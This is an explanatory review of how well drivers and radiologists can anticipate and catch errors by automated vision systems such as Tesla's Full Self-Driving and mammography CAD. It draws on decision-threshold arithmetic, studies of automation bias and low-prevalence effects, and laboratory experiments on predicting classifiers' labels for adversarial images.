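# Whether users of automated vision systems can anticipate the machine's failures and know when to intervene

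## Automated vision systems, their errors and the user's task

An automated vision system is software that interprets images from a camera or scanner and reports, marks or acts on what it finds. Carmakers use it in cars that steer and brake on their own, and hospitals use it to point out suspicious spots on X-rays and other scans. In both cases a person usually remains responsible for the outcome. The driver or doctor has to accept the machine's output when it is right and step in when it is wrong, so he or she must be able to recognize an error in time to correct it.

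Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise it continuously. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating incidents in which a car using the system stopped completely at a red light, then moved off into the intersection while the light was still red. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), some drivers complained that the system gave no warning of what it was about to do. A driver in this situation can see that the light is red, but to brake at the right moment she would also need to know that the software had misread it or would drive on regardless. A stationary car gives little sign of either.

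A radiologist who uses computer-aided detection (CAD) software has to judge both the areas it marks and the areas it leaves unmarked. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026), a review of errors in reading mammograms, includes the case of a 44-year-old woman whose screening images a radiologist read as normal on a particularly busy day. CAD software later marked an area high in the right breast, visible in only one of the X-ray views, where the tissue looked asymmetric and contained tiny calcium deposits. If the mark had been on the screen from the start, the radiologist would have had to judge whether it pointed to a real abnormality, since CAD marks harmless tissue too. It would have been harder to judge whether the unmarked areas were clear or the software had missed something there.

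### From image to label, mark or steering

Most current systems use neural networks, which engineers train on many images labelled with the right answer. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Engineers do not write a rule for what a pedestrian or a tumour looks like, so there is no written rule that would show where the system will fail.

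The simplest automated vision system is a classifier, which picks one label for an image from a fixed list. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the list has a thousand labels. The network computes a raw score for each label, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all labels. If "cat", "dog" and "fox" are the only labels and score 5, 2 and 1, "cat" gets a share of about 94 per cent. It gets the same share if the scores are −5, −8 and −9, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A high share therefore means that one label scored well above the others on the list, but the image may resemble nothing on the list. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) describes adversarial images, which someone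 has made or altered so that a classifier gives a wrong label. Some are patterns like television static that a classifier might call an armadillo.

A detector scores parts of an image and marks the places where the score passes some threshold. CAD is a detector for medical images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines such devices by their purpose of directing attention to portions of an image that may reveal abnormalities. If a manufacturer lowers the threshold, the device will catch more real abnormalities but also mark more harmless shadows.

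Driving software must also turn what the cameras record into control of the car. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's system relies only on cameras and projects a path forward based on the traffic signals, vehicles, pedestrians and roadway. The system then steers, brakes and accelerates to follow that path.

Each of these steps can go wrong in its own way. A missed object is something in the scene that the software fails to report, such as a tumour it leaves unmarked. In the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA examined, the system either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A false detection is a report of something that is not there. An outside observer can often only infer this error from the machine's behaviour. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024), an interview study with 103 users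 of Tesla's systems, includes an owner's account of a car that kept braking hard on an empty desert road. A wrong label occurs when the software finds an object but misidentifies it. Zhou and Firestone imagine a vandal who alters a 45 mph sign so that a car reads it as 75. A wrong action is a manoeuvre that the situation does not allow, such as a lane change into oncoming traffic. The software may have misread the scene, or read it correctly and planned a bad path, but the manoeuvre looks the same to the driver in either case.

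Errors are more likely when new images differ from the training images, a mismatch called distributional shift. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, cite a system for reading eye scans that worked well with one scanner but not with another, until its developers added a step to even out the differences. They warn that a system can be poor at recognising such a change and may keep making wrong predictions with full confidence. Users could in principle learn which conditions cause trouble, such as low sun or an unfamiliar scanner, and watch for them. But they may not notice the difference that causes an error, or may not think it important.

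### Expecting an error, noticing it and acting in time

Knowing when to intervene involves at least three abilities. Anticipation is judging that the machine is likely to fail on a case before its answer or action is known. Error detection is noticing that an answer or action is wrong after the machine has produced it. The third is acting on either judgement well and in time, whether by checking the output, overriding it (replacing the machine's answer with one's own) or, in a car, taking over the steering, the brakes or both.

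People can have any of these without the others. One of Nordhoff's interviewees had a hand on the wheel when the car swerved hard enough to bend the driver's wrist. The driver had not expected the swerve and noticed it instantly, but still checked the camera footage in case there had been a person in the road, and found nobody. Another heard the car beep and ask for a takeover, could not tell what was wrong, and took control anyway. That driver responded in time without foreseeing the error or knowing what it was. An eye doctor may know that the software does badly with the clinic's new scanner but be unable to tell whether a particular result is wrong. A driver may see at once that the car is crossing into the opposing lane but have no room left to correct it.

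A driver who brakes before it is clear what the car will do never finds out whether it would have handled the situation. One interviewee took over in a turn, and his passenger then told him that the car "would have turned, but it looked scary". Nordhoff concedes that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary. A driver can therefore supervise a car for years and get very little feedback on whether he predicts its failures accurately.

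### Minutes at a screen, seconds on the road

The radiologist has the easier conditions. The image and the software's marks stay in place, and there are usually minutes to look again, compare an earlier scan or ask a colleague. Disagreeing with the software takes some time, but nothing irreversible happens while the radiologist thinks. The exception is a finding the software misses, because the radiologist then has no mark to disagree with.

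In a Level 2 car, the machine's output is the movement of the car. SAE (2022), the engineering society that defines driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, states that people using these features are driving even when their feet are off the pedals, and "must constantly supervise". At Level 3, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the system drives and the human must take over on request. A Level 2 driver cannot count on such a request. In the poor-visibility crashes, NHTSA found that the system gave no alert about its impaired cameras, or gave one only immediately before the impact. In the agency's separate investigation of Teslas that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) concerns, among other things, whether the car adequately indicates the manoeuvres it is about to make.

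Even a driver who has spotted the error needs time to respond. Phil Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, uses the term perception-response time for the interval between when a person could perceive a situation and when they start to respond, and stresses that it varies a good deal between people and situations. It therefore matters who supervises the car. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, quotes an injury lawyer, Brian White, on Tesla's advertising to older drivers. White argues that the slow reactions, failing eyesight and memory problems that are reasons to want such a car also make its owner a poor backup for it.

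### Measuring suspicion, and the ways it fails

Researchers need three rates to judge a user's suspicions. The base rate of error is how often the machine is wrong across the cases the user meets. If CAD software gets 50 mammograms in 1,000 wrong, the base rate is 5 per cent. The hit rate is the share of the machine's errors that the user suspects, so a radiologist who suspects 30 of those 50 has a hit rate of 60 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the user suspects. If the same radiologist also doubts 95 of the 950 correct results, it is 10 per cent. A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a driver who distrusts every manoeuvre scores 100 per cent on both. Which combination of the two is good enough depends on the downsides of acting on a suspicion.

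When users do badly, researchers usually offer one of three explanations. The first is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces it to aviation research and defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. For example, a radiologist might see a suspicious shadow but report the image as normal because the software scored it as normal.

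Complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been reliable. Definitions vary, but according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) they generally share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. For example, a commuter whose car has steered itself for months without incident reads messages and looks up too late. The commuter misses the evidence because they aren't looking, which differs from automation bias, where someone such as a radiologist has the evidence but sets it aside. The two are hard to separate in practice. Challen and colleagues describe automation bias partly as ceasing to look for further evidence, which is close to complacency, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central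 part.

A user who pays close attention may still have the wrong mental model, meaning their own picture of how the system works and where it fails. A driver who wrongly believes that her car's cameras can cope with any glare that dazzles her will relax when she should be watching the road. Mental models come from many sources, including the product's name. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany called the old name misleading, but still calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Driver Assistance Technologies* that NHTSA told consumers little about the intended use and limits of partial automation. Some owners do their own research. One of Nordhoff's interviewees tries every software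 update on the same stretches of road, which is sensible because an update can make a mental model out of date.

In 1997, well before neural networks reached the road, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's terms for two errors in relying on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They held that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored how rare the thing to be detected was. A warning that makes users more suspicious may reduce misuse but increase disuse, unless it also helps them recognize which cases to be suspicious of.

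### What different kinds of evidence can show

Decision theory can show how accurately users must predict the machine's failures for their interventions to do more good than harm, but real users' hit rates and false-alarm rates must be measured.

Laboratory prediction tests come closest to measuring anticipation by itself, because participants commit to an answer before they learn the machine's. Zhou and Firestone showed people odd images, told them that a machine had recognised a familiar object in each, and in several experiments asked them to pick the machine's label from a set of options. This tests whether people can guess *which* label a machine gave. A supervisor needs to know *whether* the label will be wrong, and someone could be good at the first task but poor at the second.

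Studies with planted errors measure error detection and automation bias by having experimenters insert wrong machine answers on purpose. The experimenters therefore know exactly which answers are wrong, but a weakness of the design is that they also decide how often errors occur. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 12 of the last 40 suggestions were incorrect and no real product was involved. It cautions that such a study measures how readers respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, which may differ from how they treat a tool they use every day.

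In simulators and on test tracks, researchers can stage a failure at a known moment and time the driver's response, though participants know they are in a study and may be more alert than they would be on the way home. Data from public roads reflect real driving with real consequences, but the records are incomplete. NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes, and researchers cannot tell from a log of takeovers which ones were needed. Results from clinics and screening programmes cover what patients care about most, such as how many cancers the reader and the software find together and how many healthy people they recall for further tests. These results measure the joint performance of human and machine, which can be good even if the reader cannot tell when the software is wrong.

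## When a suspicion of error justifies intervening

A user who suspects that the machine is wrong still has to decide whether to act on the suspicion. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong, given that she suspects it. Let *L* be the loss she avoids by intervening when the machine is wrong, and *C* the cost of intervening when it was right. Intervening gains her *L* with probability *p* and costs her *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It pays on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

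*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* and *C* are equal, she should intervene only when the machine is more likely to be wrong than right. If *L* is nine times *C*, a 10 per cent chance of error is enough.

Medicine has long had the same rule for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula, with *B* in place of *L* and *H* in place of *C*. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) applies this kind of reasoning to automation. Its criterion for assigning a failure-detection task to a person or a machine requires the miss and false-alarm probabilities of both, the costs and benefits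 of their decisions, and the prior probability of a failure.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about images and gets 50 wrong. A user with a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would suspect 35 of the 50 errors, but also 190 of the 950 correct answers. Only 35 of her 225 suspicions (15.6 per cent) would be right.

If she overrides all 225 answers, she corrects 35 errors but makes 190 correct answers wrong. The 15 errors she never suspected remain, so the total number of errors rises from 50 to 205. Overriding could still be worthwhile if the errors she removes are much more serious than the ones she adds. She avoids *L* 35 times and incurs *C* 190 times, so *L* must be more than about 5.4 times *C*.

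She does better by rechecking the 225 cases with a second method that is right 90 per cent of the time. The recheck gets about 22 or 23 of them wrong, which together with the 15 unsuspected errors makes about 38. This gain depends on her suspicions. If she rechecked 225 cases picked at random, the total would rise to about 61, because the recheck is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the machine 5 per cent. Rechecking reduces errors only in a group of cases where the machine is wrong more often than the recheck.

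Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) includes this middle option. A doctor can withhold treatment, test first or treat at once, and two threshold probabilities separate the three choices. The supervisor of a machine can similarly accept, recheck or override its answer. If both kinds of error are equally bad and a 90 per cent accurate recheck takes no time or money, she should accept the answer when *p* is below 10 per cent, override it when *p* is above 90 per cent, and recheck in between. If the recheck does take time or money, the range for rechecking narrows at both ends.

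A suspicion carries information only if the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. When they are equal, *p* is the base rate, and the user might as well choose cases at random. Something close to this happened in *Putting a human in the loop*, an experiment that did not involve images, in which people supervised an algorithm that predicted others' performance. They adjusted 60 per cent of its least accurate recommendations and 64 per cent of the rest.

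### Takeovers and overrides

On an empty road, a needless takeover takes a moment's effort and perhaps jerks the wheel, while a justified one may prevent a collision. If *L* is 1,000 times *C*, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, so even a very slight suspicion of error justifies taking over.

With a threshold that low, the user should intervene whether or not she suspects an error. In the example, 15 of the 775 answers that she does *not* suspect are wrong, or 1.9 per cent. Once *L* is more than about 51 times *C*, it is better to intervene in those cases too, which in a car means driving it herself. Below a ratio of 5.4, she should leave the machine alone even when she suspects an error. Her suspicions affect the best decision only between those two values. Many driving errors probably fall in that range, since a hesitant turn or a missed exit is a nuisance and not a crash. A needless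 takeover can also be dangerous, because braking hard with a lorry close behind can cause the accident that the driver feared.

In the clinic, the stakes depend on the direction of the override. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, estimated that detecting a cancer is worth about 162 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy woman. If the software has cleared a mammogram, overriding it means recalling the woman for further tests. *L* is then 162 times *C*, so the radiologist should override if the chance of cancer is above roughly 0.6 per cent. If the software has marked a cancer, dismissing a correct mark sends a sick woman home, so the radiologist should be more than 99.4 per cent sure that the mark is false before dismissing it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) builds this asymmetry into a simulation by setting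 separate thresholds for accepting the AI's positive and negative readings.

Abbey and colleagues inferred the figure of 162 from readings in a screening trial rather than measuring patients' losses directly, and their estimates ranged from 66 to 227 depending on the method. They assumed that clinics already strike the best balance between missed cancers and false alarms. According to *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, programmes in different countries strike that balance differently, accepting more or fewer false-positive recalls to find one more cancer, and the Netherlands has traditionally recalled very few women.

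### The same skill with a better machine

The user's skill at spotting errors can lose most of its value as the machine improves, even if she stays just as skilled. The table keeps her hit rate at 70 per cent and her false-alarm rate at 20 per cent, and changes only the machine's error rate.

| Machine's error rate | Suspicions per 1,000 cases | Share of suspicions that are right | *L*/*C* above which overriding pays | Errors without and with a 90% accurate recheck |
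|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 46.7% | 1.1 | 200 → 90 |
| 5% | 225 | 15.6% | 5.4 | 50 → 38 |
| 1% | 205 | 3.4% | 28 | 10 → 24 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.3% | 285 | 1 → 20 |

She raises more false alarms with the best machine than with the worst, about 200 compared with 160, because a better machine gives more correct answers that she can wrongly suspect. It also leaves almost no errors for her to catch. At a machine error rate of 1 per cent, the recheck, which used to help, more than doubles the number of errors. With these hit and false-alarm rates, it reduces errors only when the machine is wrong in more than about 3 per cent of cases. For the recheck to remain useful as the machine improves, the user needs to make it more accurate or raise fewer false alarms.

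The same arithmetic applies to automated warnings. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that an alarm that detects most impending collisions, and is unlikely to sound on any given occasion when there is no danger, can still be wrong most of the times it sounds because collisions are so rare.

### The always-trust baseline

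Anyone who claims to predict a machine's errors should do better than the always-trust baseline, which is the score of someone who predicts that the machine is right every time. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, that baseline is 95 per cent. The user in the example correctly suspects 35 errors and correctly trusts 760 answers, so her predictions are right only 79.5 per cent of the time.

Her suspicions are still well above chance. If she had picked 225 cases at random, she would have caught about 11 errors instead of 35. A researcher who compared her with random guessing would correctly report that she can predict the machine's failures, but this wouldn't show that she should override it. The raw score doesn't settle the question either, because it counts a missed tumour and a needless second look as equal mistakes. If they aren't equally harmful, the fair comparison is between the total harm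 from always trusting the machine, 50*L*, and the total harm from acting on every suspicion, 15*L* + 190*C*. Acting on every suspicion does less harm when *L* is more than 5.4 times *C*, as before.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) provides data for comparing participants' accuracy with that of someone who always followed the algorithm. Participants judged whether an image contained a letter T among similar shapes, with help from a mock algorithm that drew a box around the shape it identified as the T. With an algorithm that was right half the time, participants answered 87 per cent of trials correctly. Someone who always followed the box would have scored about 67 per cent, which is more than half because the algorithm sometimes boxed the wrong shape in an image that did contain a T, so "present" was still the right answer.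 With an algorithm that was right 95 per cent of the time, participants scored 97 per cent, the same as someone who always followed the box would have scored. Two later experiments used less carefully selected participants. With a 90 per cent accurate algorithm, four of the six groups scored 91 or 92 per cent, slightly below the 93 per cent they would have scored by always following the box, even though they had caught some of the algorithm's errors.

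By the same comparison, people who receive advice from real AI systems do worse on average than if they always deferred. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten sets of judgements, on subjects from skin cancer and colonoscopy to hotel reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time if the AI was wrong and 66 per cent of the time if it was right, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But the AI was right in most of these disagreements, and the averages imply that people ended up correct in about 52 per cent of them, against 62 per cent if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Deferring is not always better, though. In a set of book reviews, people working alone were more accurate than the AI, at 88 per cent against 84.

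### Time, effort and rare errors

*L* is the loss that an intervention avoids, so it shrinks as time runs out. A driver who brakes too late may prevent nothing. Drivers also have no time for a second opinion, so they usually have to choose between accepting the machine's output and taking over. Expecting a hazard can save a good deal of time. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants responded to a warned hazard in 0.28 seconds on average when every trial contained one, and in 1.67 seconds when only half did. A car at 100 km/h travels nearly 40 metres in the extra 1.39 seconds. The two averages come from different experiments, so the rarity of hazards may not account for the whole difference.

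Monitoring takes effort in all 1,000 cases, including those in which the user suspects nothing. If *L* is ten times *C*, acting on her suspicions saves 350*C* and loses 190*C*, a net gain of 160*C*. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile only if the effort amounts to less than 0.16*C* per case. With a machine that errs 1 per cent of the time, acting on the same suspicions would lose more than it saved even if monitoring were effortless.

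Her hit rate probably wouldn't stay at 70 per cent, either. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with the human operator, who remains responsible for abnormal conditions. One of these problems is that people tend to miss things they seldom see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, where about 1 per cent of cases then had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, they missed 12 per cent. The setting differed as well as how common cancer was, but one would expect radiologists to try harder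 in the hospital, with what seemed to be real patients, and so to miss fewer cancers there.

People miss even very dangerous road hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second. When participants received feedback on their answers, they missed the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4 per cent of clips as when they appeared in half. Telling participants about the effect beforehand made no difference. The effect was smaller without feedback, which matters here because a supervising driver seldom learns whether a suspicion was right.

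Matzen and colleagues found something similar to the results for cancers and road hazards when they tested machine errors with a mock algorithm. Participants could identify a false box by looking at the letter inside it, but they did so less reliably when the algorithm was 95 per cent accurate than when it was 50 per cent accurate. The effect was weaker in the later experiments and sometimes reversed. The evidence that people miss rare machine errors is therefore thinner than the evidence that they miss rare targets in general.

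Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list three possible mechanisms for the effect. People may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or direct their attention less towards the target's features. Showing people which parts of a display they have not looked at does not help. Becker and colleagues reduced the effect by interspersing extra trials that had known targets and feedback, but mainly for targets that resembled the extra ones. If this carries over to supervision, planting a few false detections would do little to help users notice missed objects.

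Demanding stronger evidence can be a sensible response to a better machine. *Signal detection theory* separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the amount of evidence they require before they respond, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind. In the theory's standard model, the user with rates of 70 and 20 per cent could apply the same ability more strictly and have rates of about 25 and 2 per cent. With a machine that errs 1 per cent of the time, about 11 per cent of her suspicions would then be right instead of 3.4, but she would catch only two or three errors out of ten instead of seven. The stricter standard is better unless *L* is more than about 40 times *C*. *L* may well be that large when a tumour or a pedestrian is involved, so the habit of demanding stronger evidence, which serves people well in ordinary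 life, can fail them where errors matter most.

### Known costs, fixed rates and independent rechecks

The user's hit and false-alarm rates vary with the mix of cases, although the calculation treats them as fixed. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists a set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, the radiologists caught 81 per cent of the cancers and cleared 67 per cent of the healthy women. Those who had read the same images in ordinary screening had caught 61 per cent and cleared 98 per cent. Rates measured in a laboratory where errors are common may therefore be a poor guide to rates in a clinic where errors are rare.

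Users may not know the base rate either. At the end of one experiment, Matzen and colleagues asked 208 participants how accurate the algorithm had been. Only 68 chose the right figure, while 98 guessed too low and 42 too high. With the 50 per cent accurate algorithm, those who overestimated its accuracy did worse on the trials it got wrong.

Another assumption is that the stakes are independent of the chance of error. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the classic medical threshold fails when probabilities and outcomes depend on each other. A driver may be most suspicious in dense traffic, where a missed error and a needless swerve are both more dangerous than usual, so average values of *L* and *C* would mislead her. The example also allows only two answers. With a thousand possible labels, a user can correctly reject a classifier's label and still replace it with another wrong one.

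The most fragile assumption is that the recheck's errors are independent of the machine's. A recheck might be right in 92 per cent of the cases the machine gets right, but in only half of those it gets wrong. It would still be about 90 per cent accurate over all 1,000 cases, but using it on the 225 suspected cases would leave about 48 errors in total, hardly better than the original 50. Berger and colleagues found a similar weakness in second human judges who had not seen the AI's answer. When the AI and a first person disagreed, these judges backed the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right but rejected it only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

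A second machine may be a worse check on a suspected error than a second person, because it is more likely to share the first machine's mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether four AI models and human judges could detect synthetic legal evidence, using 999 images. The correlation between any two models' successes and failures was 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means that they were right and wrong on exactly the same images. The correlation between humans and a model was 0.26 to 0.34.

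People can also overlook how much their own judgement has in common with the machine's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own assessments, although both drew on the same image. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake and finds that, beyond a certain level of AI ability, the AI alone outperforms a person who uses it but ignores the overlap, whereas a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always add something.

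## Laboratory tests of whether people can predict a classifier's errors

Users' suspicions that a machine is wrong are worth acting on only if they match its real errors closely enough. Psychologists have tested this match most directly with classifiers, because they can run a classifier on thousands of pictures, collect the ones it gets wrong and ask people about them. Zhou and Firestone ran the best-known series of such tests, eight experiments with separate groups of people recruited online, 200 in each of the first seven and 400 in the last.

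### Eight experiments with adversarial images

The experimenters told participants about a machine that names what is in pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers". They said they had collected the pictures that had produced those answers, and asked participants to guess the machine's answers.

An evolutionary algorithm produced the 48 pictures in Experiment 1 by repeatedly varying images and keeping those that the classifier AlexNet, an influential early neural network, scored highly as some object. The pictures were patterns of lines and colours, such as a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled a bagel. Participants saw each picture with two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 pictures. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

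Someone could do this by noticing that the blob and a bagel are both orange-yellow while a pinwheel is not. In Experiment 2, the alternative was therefore AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". In Experiment 3a, participants chose from all 48 labels at once.

The later experiments used four other sets of images. In Experiment 4, participants saw five photographs of one kind of object, such as robins, and had to pick which of eight pictures resembling television static a classifier had labelled as that object. Experiment 5 used handwritten digits with some pixels altered. Participants had to say which digit the classifier had labelled each image as, and the digit actually written was not an option. Experiment 6 used photographs with a small patch of altered pixels near one corner, including a subway train that a classifier labelled a milk can. Experiment 7 used computer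 renderings of objects with a misleading surface texture, such as an orange that a classifier labelled a power drill.

Zhou and Firestone reported the average rate of agreement with the machine only for Experiment 1. For the other experiments, they reported how many participants agreed with it more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the missing averages from the public data.

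| Experiment | Images | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolved patterns | 2, random alternative | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| 2 | Evolved patterns | 2, machine's second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 3a | Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 3b | Evolved patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
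| 4 | Television static | 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Altered digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| 6 | Photographs with a patch | 2, random alternative | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 7 | Textured 3D objects | 2, random alternative | 83% | 60% | 50% |

These results don't show whether people can tell when a machine will fail. Every picture in the series had produced a surprising answer, and participants knew it. They never had to separate the machine's errors from its correct answers, so the experiments provide neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. Being able to guess the odd label could help someone who has already noticed something wrong with a road sign work out how the car may have classified it, but it would not help them notice the problem.

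### Counting people and counting answers

In Experiment 1, participants matched AlexNet on an average of 74 per cent of the pictures, and 98 per cent of participants matched it on more than half. Both figures come from the same answers. The 98 per cent counts a participant who matched AlexNet on 25 of the 48 pictures the same as one who matched it on all 48. If everyone had matched it on only 25, or 52 per cent, that figure would have been 100 per cent. It therefore shows that nearly everyone had some ability to predict AlexNet's answers, while the 74 per cent average shows how much.

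The gap is widest where participants chose from 48 labels. Guessing produces one match in 48 on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of the people who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, under this rule, 45 per cent of participants would appear to agree with the machine by guessing alone, since about 26 per cent would get two or more matches and 37 per cent would get exactly one. The real figure was 88 per cent, so participants clearly got some information from the pictures. But none of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the machine on as many as half of the pictures.

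A supervisor would want to know how often people are right, but the average scores are hard to compare because the experiments offered different numbers of options. One rough correction assumes that people either know the machine's answer or guess blindly. With two options, 74 per cent agreement would mean that they knew the answer for 48 per cent of the pictures. The same calculation gives 23 per cent for Experiment 2 and 8 per cent for Experiment 3a. The pictures and the classifier's answers were the same in all three, and only the wrong options changed. The drop is easier to explain if people were ruling out labels that obviously didn't fit than if they knew what AlexNet would say.

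The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) applied a stricter test, counting only participants whose individual scores were too high to attribute to luck. In Experiment 1, 81 per cent passed instead of 98, and in Experiment 2, 31 per cent instead of 91. For the television static the share fell to 8 per cent, partly because there were only eight trials and a participant had to get about five right to pass. The figures for Experiments 1 and 2 are more informative because each had 48 trials.

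According to the post, participants in the digit experiment also answered "8" far more often than any other digit, regardless of how the machine had classified the image. Much of their apparent insight into the machine in this experiment may therefore have been a preference for answering "8". Perhaps stray pixels tend to close the gaps in a digit and make it look more like an 8.

### Predicting the machine or naming the picture

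Experiment 3b used the same pictures and labels as 3a but did not mention the machine. The experimenters asked "What is this?" and told participants to pick the best label. These participants' answers matched AlexNet's on 9.96 per cent of the pictures, compared with 10.12 per cent for the people in 3a, who had tried to think like a machine.

Zhou and Firestone concluded that the agreement did not depend on the unusual instructions and reflected a more general overlap between human and machine classification. That is a reasonable reading for comparing human and machine vision, but it is less encouraging for predicting machines, because participants who tried to predict AlexNet did no better than participants who had never heard of it. Both groups may have been labelling the pictures themselves, and *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* points out that no further experiment distinguished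 this from predicting the machine. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, report from their earlier work that people tend to assume an AI's decision process mirrors their own, which would produce this result.

Using one's own answer as a prediction works well for a picture that looks like nothing in particular, since person and machine both choose the closest label. But people who always predict this way will foresee an error only when they would make it themselves, so they miss the errors that matter to a supervisor. If a car's software mistakes a pedestrian for a post, for example, a driver who sees a pedestrian will predict that the software will identify one too.

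Experiments 5 to 7 come closer to this situation, because the pictures had an obvious identity that the machine had missed. Participants couldn't give that identity as their answer, so they had to look for what might have misled the machine. They did well in Experiment 6, with 73 per cent agreement. But the altered patch sometimes looked like a tiny version of the object that the machine reported, as the designers of the attack had noticed. A participant who saw a miniature milk can in the corner could name it without knowing how classifiers work. With the digits, where the alterations formed no such picture, agreement was only five percentage points above chance.

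### Better alternatives and different pictures

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and curvature. They first examined each picture. A few of the supposedly meaningless patterns depicted the object named by the machine's label, most clearly one of a chain-link fence, and people agreed with the label for these. Others had a feature that fit the machine's label but also fit several other labels, such as the repeated rectangles in the picture labelled "computer keyboard". On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, the most popular choice differed from the machine's for at least three-quarters of the pictures.

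They then ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people. In the first, they took ten of the original pictures and offered four labels for each. One group saw the machine's label with three random ones and picked the machine's label 50 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The other group saw the machine's label with three wrong ones chosen because they shared a visible feature with the picture. For example, the machine had labelled a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, so the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This group picked the machine's label 28.5 per cent of the time. The machine had given its label a confidence of more than 99 per cent with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including the alternatives shown to this group.

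The second experiment used different images of the same objects. The evolutionary algorithm had produced five images for each object, all of which fooled the network with the same high confidence. A preliminary group of 100 people voted on which of the five looked most and least like the object. New participants who saw the images voted most similar agreed with the network's labels well above chance, while those who saw the least similar agreed less often than chance. So correctly predicting that a network will label one pattern a penguin is weak evidence that a person could do the same for the next.

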